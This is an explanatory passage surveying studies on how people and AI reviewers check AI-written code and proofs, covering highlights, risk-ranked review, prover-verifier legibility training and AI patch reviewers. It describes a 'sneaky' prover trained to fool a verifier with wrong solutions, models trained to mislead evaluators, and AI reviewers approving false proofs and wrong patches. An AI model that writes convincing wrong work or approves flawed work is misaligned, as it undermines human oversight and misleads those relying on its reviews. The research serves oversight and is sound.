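Programmers changed the likely edits five times as often as the other tokens, but changed the improbable tokens only about 1.4 times as often. They were significantly faster when the likely edits were highlighted than when the improbable tokens were. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

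One of the tasks shows why the improbable tokens were a poor guide. The program had to write a number in base 7, and Codex's main mistake was to add an extra 0 to every answer. The likely-edit highlight marked that 0, while the highlights for improbable tokens marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A model spreads its probabilities whenever it has several good options, such as names for a new variable, and it can assign a high probability to a mistake. So bugs in AI-generated code may stand out only a little in the model's own probabilities. Even the ratio of 1.4 may be too high, since people may have changed some tokens only because they were highlighted.

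The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key, which nobody has for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest predicting edits from records of what programmers usually change, but those predictions would be less accurate. Even the highlights in the study saved only 40 seconds on average, though the saving would probably have been larger without the time limit. The highlights could also lead programmers to stop looking for errors too early. A programmer who deleted the highlighted 0 passed every test she had been given, but her program still failed on one unusual input.

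### Ranking files and lines by risk

An agent's change may affect ten files, and highlighted words don't help a reviewer decide which file to open first. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 17 practitioners to design a tool to help with this decision. A central complaint was that an agent presents every part of a change with the same confidence, so the reviewer has to check all of it.

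The tool has three levels. An overview shows how the change fits into the program, with diagrams and a machine-written tour. A file view ranks files and lines by risk and displays the verdict of an AI "judge" as traffic lights. A detailed view splits the change into chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests.

The risk ranking uses the project's history, rating files and lines that people have rarely changed as risky and those they have changed frequently as safer. This may be a reasonable guide to how much damage a mistake would do, and a reviewer should look harder where a mistake would do more damage, even if mistakes are no more common there. But it is a doubtful guide to where the mistakes are. Some functions change often because programmers keep getting them wrong. The tool would also rate the delivery-charge function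 as fairly safe if the online shop often revised its delivery rules, although that function was receiving the wrong total.

One proposed view, which shows how many tokens the agent used on each part of the program, comes closer to natural friction. It helps a reviewer see what the agent may have neglected or overcomplicated, and polishing the final code wouldn't remove this trace. A record of the developer's prompts might serve the same purpose, since a function that took nine attempts resembles a paragraph that a mathematician rewrote several times. When Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers for *Choose Your Own Adventure*, one said that such a record would show "which sections to look at more". Another didn't care how the author had prompted the AI system as long as the code worked. Both traces are useful only if faults are more common where the agent or the developer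 worked harder, which somebody would have to measure.

Heander and colleagues showed an animated demonstration of their tool to 43 practitioners. Sixty-three per cent expected it to reduce the overall effort of review, and 52 per cent expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. None of the respondents had used the tool, and about a third had taken part in the workshops. The researchers discarded another 54 responses because they appeared to be machine-written. Many respondents also wanted colours to show the AI system's confidence in each chunk. If those colours were based on token probabilities, they would have the weakness found in the experiment with Codex.

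The judge has a similar problem, because its verdicts are also the output of a language model. Heander and colleagues would use these verdicts only to direct the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer would make the decision.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer could also try to make the whole text quicker to check. If the reader of the 40-step proof could check 20 steps in the time 10 used to take, she would have a 50% chance of finding the error without any marks.

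Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than with the original model's solutions.

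The researchers then trained two models against each other, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scores them. Each round starts with the verifier, which learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions to score the right ones higher. The prover then writes solutions in a role that the researchers assign at random. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. If v is a solution's score relative to the average for the same problem and role, the reward is

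$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The next verifier trains partly on the sneaky solutions, so it learns to reject errors that the previous one accepted. Wen and colleagues had taught models to mislead people by rewarding answers that evaluators found convincing. Here the researchers know the right answers, so they can penalize the helpful prover for convincing wrong ones.

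Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and people became better at judging its solutions. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover was much more accurate. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only to get right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid the tax by solving the problem in whatever way works and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

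The method needs an answer key for training, which exists for grade-school problems but not for open research problems. What a model learns from solved problems might carry over to unsolved ones, but this experiment didn't test that. It also measured whether people could judge a solution in 45 seconds, which is very different from understanding a research proof. The sneaky prover could still be useful, because it produces wrong solutions whose flaws are hard to spot, and researchers need such solutions to test reviewers.

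Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

### A second model as reviewer

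Teams that use AI reviewers often pair similar models in this way. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three related models as reviewers of 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Using stricter tests and some later corrections of their own, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

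Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the surrounding code and run tests. More effort meant fewer wrong patches accepted, and these are the results at high effort:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
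| Sonnet | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted between 45 and 78 per cent of the wrong patches and rejected between 6 and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Opus at high effort still accepted eight of the other 23, about a third.

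The comments were more useful than the verdicts. Opus at high effort accepted 25 wrong patches but described the defect in 14 of those reviews. It also described the defect in 22 of its rejections, so its comments identified the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches. A team might therefore do better by giving the comments to a human reviewer than by relying on the verdict. But concerns also have to be rarer in reviews of correct patches than in reviews of wrong ones, and Shen and colleagues did not count how often the reviewers raised concerns about correct patches that they accepted.

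Review by a second model helps much less if the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one program out of ten, and a reviewer normally misses half of all mistakes. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's mistakes, 5 per cent of the programs are still wrong after review. If the reviewer misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent, all 10 per cent are still wrong, and the reviewer has approved them.

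Reviewers can also share blind spots with each other. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They missed 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected if their misses were unrelated. Some of this overlap may come from patches that are hard for any reviewer, or acceptable after all, rather than from shared blind spots. But Haiku caught only five of the 26 wrong patches that Opus missed. Asking the same model again didn't help either, since Opus reached the same verdict in all 20 of the high-effort reviews it repeated.

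Opus also seemed to have memorised many of Django's official fixes during training. At high effort, it accepted 57 per cent of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the official fix in full, and 31 per cent when it could reproduce only part of it. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorised fix, but the problems whose fixes it could fully reproduce may also have been harder to review.

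Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, calculated the statistics, drafted the paper and did much of the coding, so readers of this study face a version of the problem it investigates. No person checked the coding of which defects the reviews named, so the figure of 36 out of 55 is less certain than the acceptance rates. Shen also develops a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way. However, the researchers registered the plan for Opus in advance, published their data and code, and listed their departures from the plan.

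AI reviewers of informal proofs can't run a test suite on the whole argument. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites two benchmarks that show how they can fail. In QEDBench, AI judges gave nearly perfect scores to some demonstrably false derivations. AI systems may also accept a false claim instead of challenging it. In BrokenMath, the best model tested wrote "proofs" of about 29 per cent of the false theorems it received. These results are reasons to ask an AI reviewer for evidence that a person can check, such as a counterexample, as well as a score.

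### Tests the reader can repeat

Koren, an economist at Ben-Gurion University, compared three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on one open problem: how to design incentives that discourage students from choosing easy courses and teachers from grading leniently. In one run, Claude wrote a complete paper under strict instructions about rigour, with no outside check. In another, Claude proposed results, OpenAI's Codex (by then an agent running GPT-5.5) tried to refute them, and Koren judged the objections and ran simulations. In the last, several agents worked as a research team that had to flag every unproven step and submit its results to an AI reviewer.

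The unchecked paper looked the most finished but contained no numerical tests. The team's output had been through far more checking but looked rough, with unproven steps flagged and one goal marked as a failure.

Codex found three false claims in Claude's proposals. One was that a system of payments to teachers could balance exactly. Each teacher benefits from attracting students, and the payment cancels this benefit, which is β log s for a teacher with a share s of the students. It then adds an amount h that depends only on the other teachers' grades. With two teachers whose average grades are G₁ and G₂, the payments add up to zero only if

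$$\beta \log s_1 + \beta \log s_2 = h_1(G_2) + h_2(G_1).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to G₁ and then G₂ gives zero on the right, because neither term there contains both grades. The left side gives 2βη²s₁s₂, where η measures how strongly students respond to grades, and this is positive. The payments therefore can't balance for all grades. A reader who knows calculus can check this in a few minutes, no matter how polished the rest of the paper is.

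The team's reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading. In a small worked example, a teacher who always reported the expected grade scored −1.130, higher than the −1.348 scored by a teacher who graded honestly. One such counterexample refutes the claim that honest grading always scores best. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a claim is true. If a claim fails in 1 per cent of cases, 300 random tests will all miss the failure about 5 per cent of the time. If it fails only in some very special case, random tests will almost never find the failure.

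A list of unproven steps should be highly informative because it shows readers where the gaps are. But a model can list only the gaps it detects. Koren's unchecked paper stated some of its limitations, but the balanced-payments claim looked plausible until a different model challenged it.

Koren also found that the unchecked run and the team reached the same central formula, but treats this as only modest support because the same model produced both. The comparison covers one problem, one operator and three quite different designs, so it shows that how polished a result looks may not match how well it was checked, but not how often this happens. Codex also raised many false objections, and Koren had to check the algebra to separate them from the real ones. Koren doesn't report how many there were, so the three catches don't give a detection rate.

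### What each costs the reader

Highlights take the least effort to use because they add nothing to read, but a reader who follows uninformative ones wastes some of her time. Three levels of views take time to learn and work through, and only a trial on real reviews could show whether they save more time than they take. Training a model for legibility adds no work for the reader, but the model may solve fewer problems.

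AI reviews cost cents, but a person still has to deal with the results. Suppose 600 patches arrive and 100 are wrong, which is roughly the error rate Shen and colleagues give for Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. At the rates they measured, Opus at high effort would review all 600 for about $72 and reject 55 wrong patches and 29 correct ones. Somebody would have to look at those 84 rejections, and 45 wrong patches would remain among the 516 that Opus accepted. Haiku at medium effort would cost about $2 but reject 36 wrong patches and 100 correct ones, so nearly three in four of its rejections would be false alarms. Reading a false alarm can still be useful, since most of those in the study described a real defect that Django's official fix also had.

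Repeatable tests put most of the work on the author, who has to run them, deal with the objections and keep the list of gaps up to date. Formal checking leaves the reader the least work, because she has to judge only the statement and its definitions. With an informal test, she has to understand the claim well enough to know whether the test covers it, and she needs the code. If the author writes only that 10,000 simulations agreed with the theorem, the reader has to take the author's word for it or write the simulations herself.
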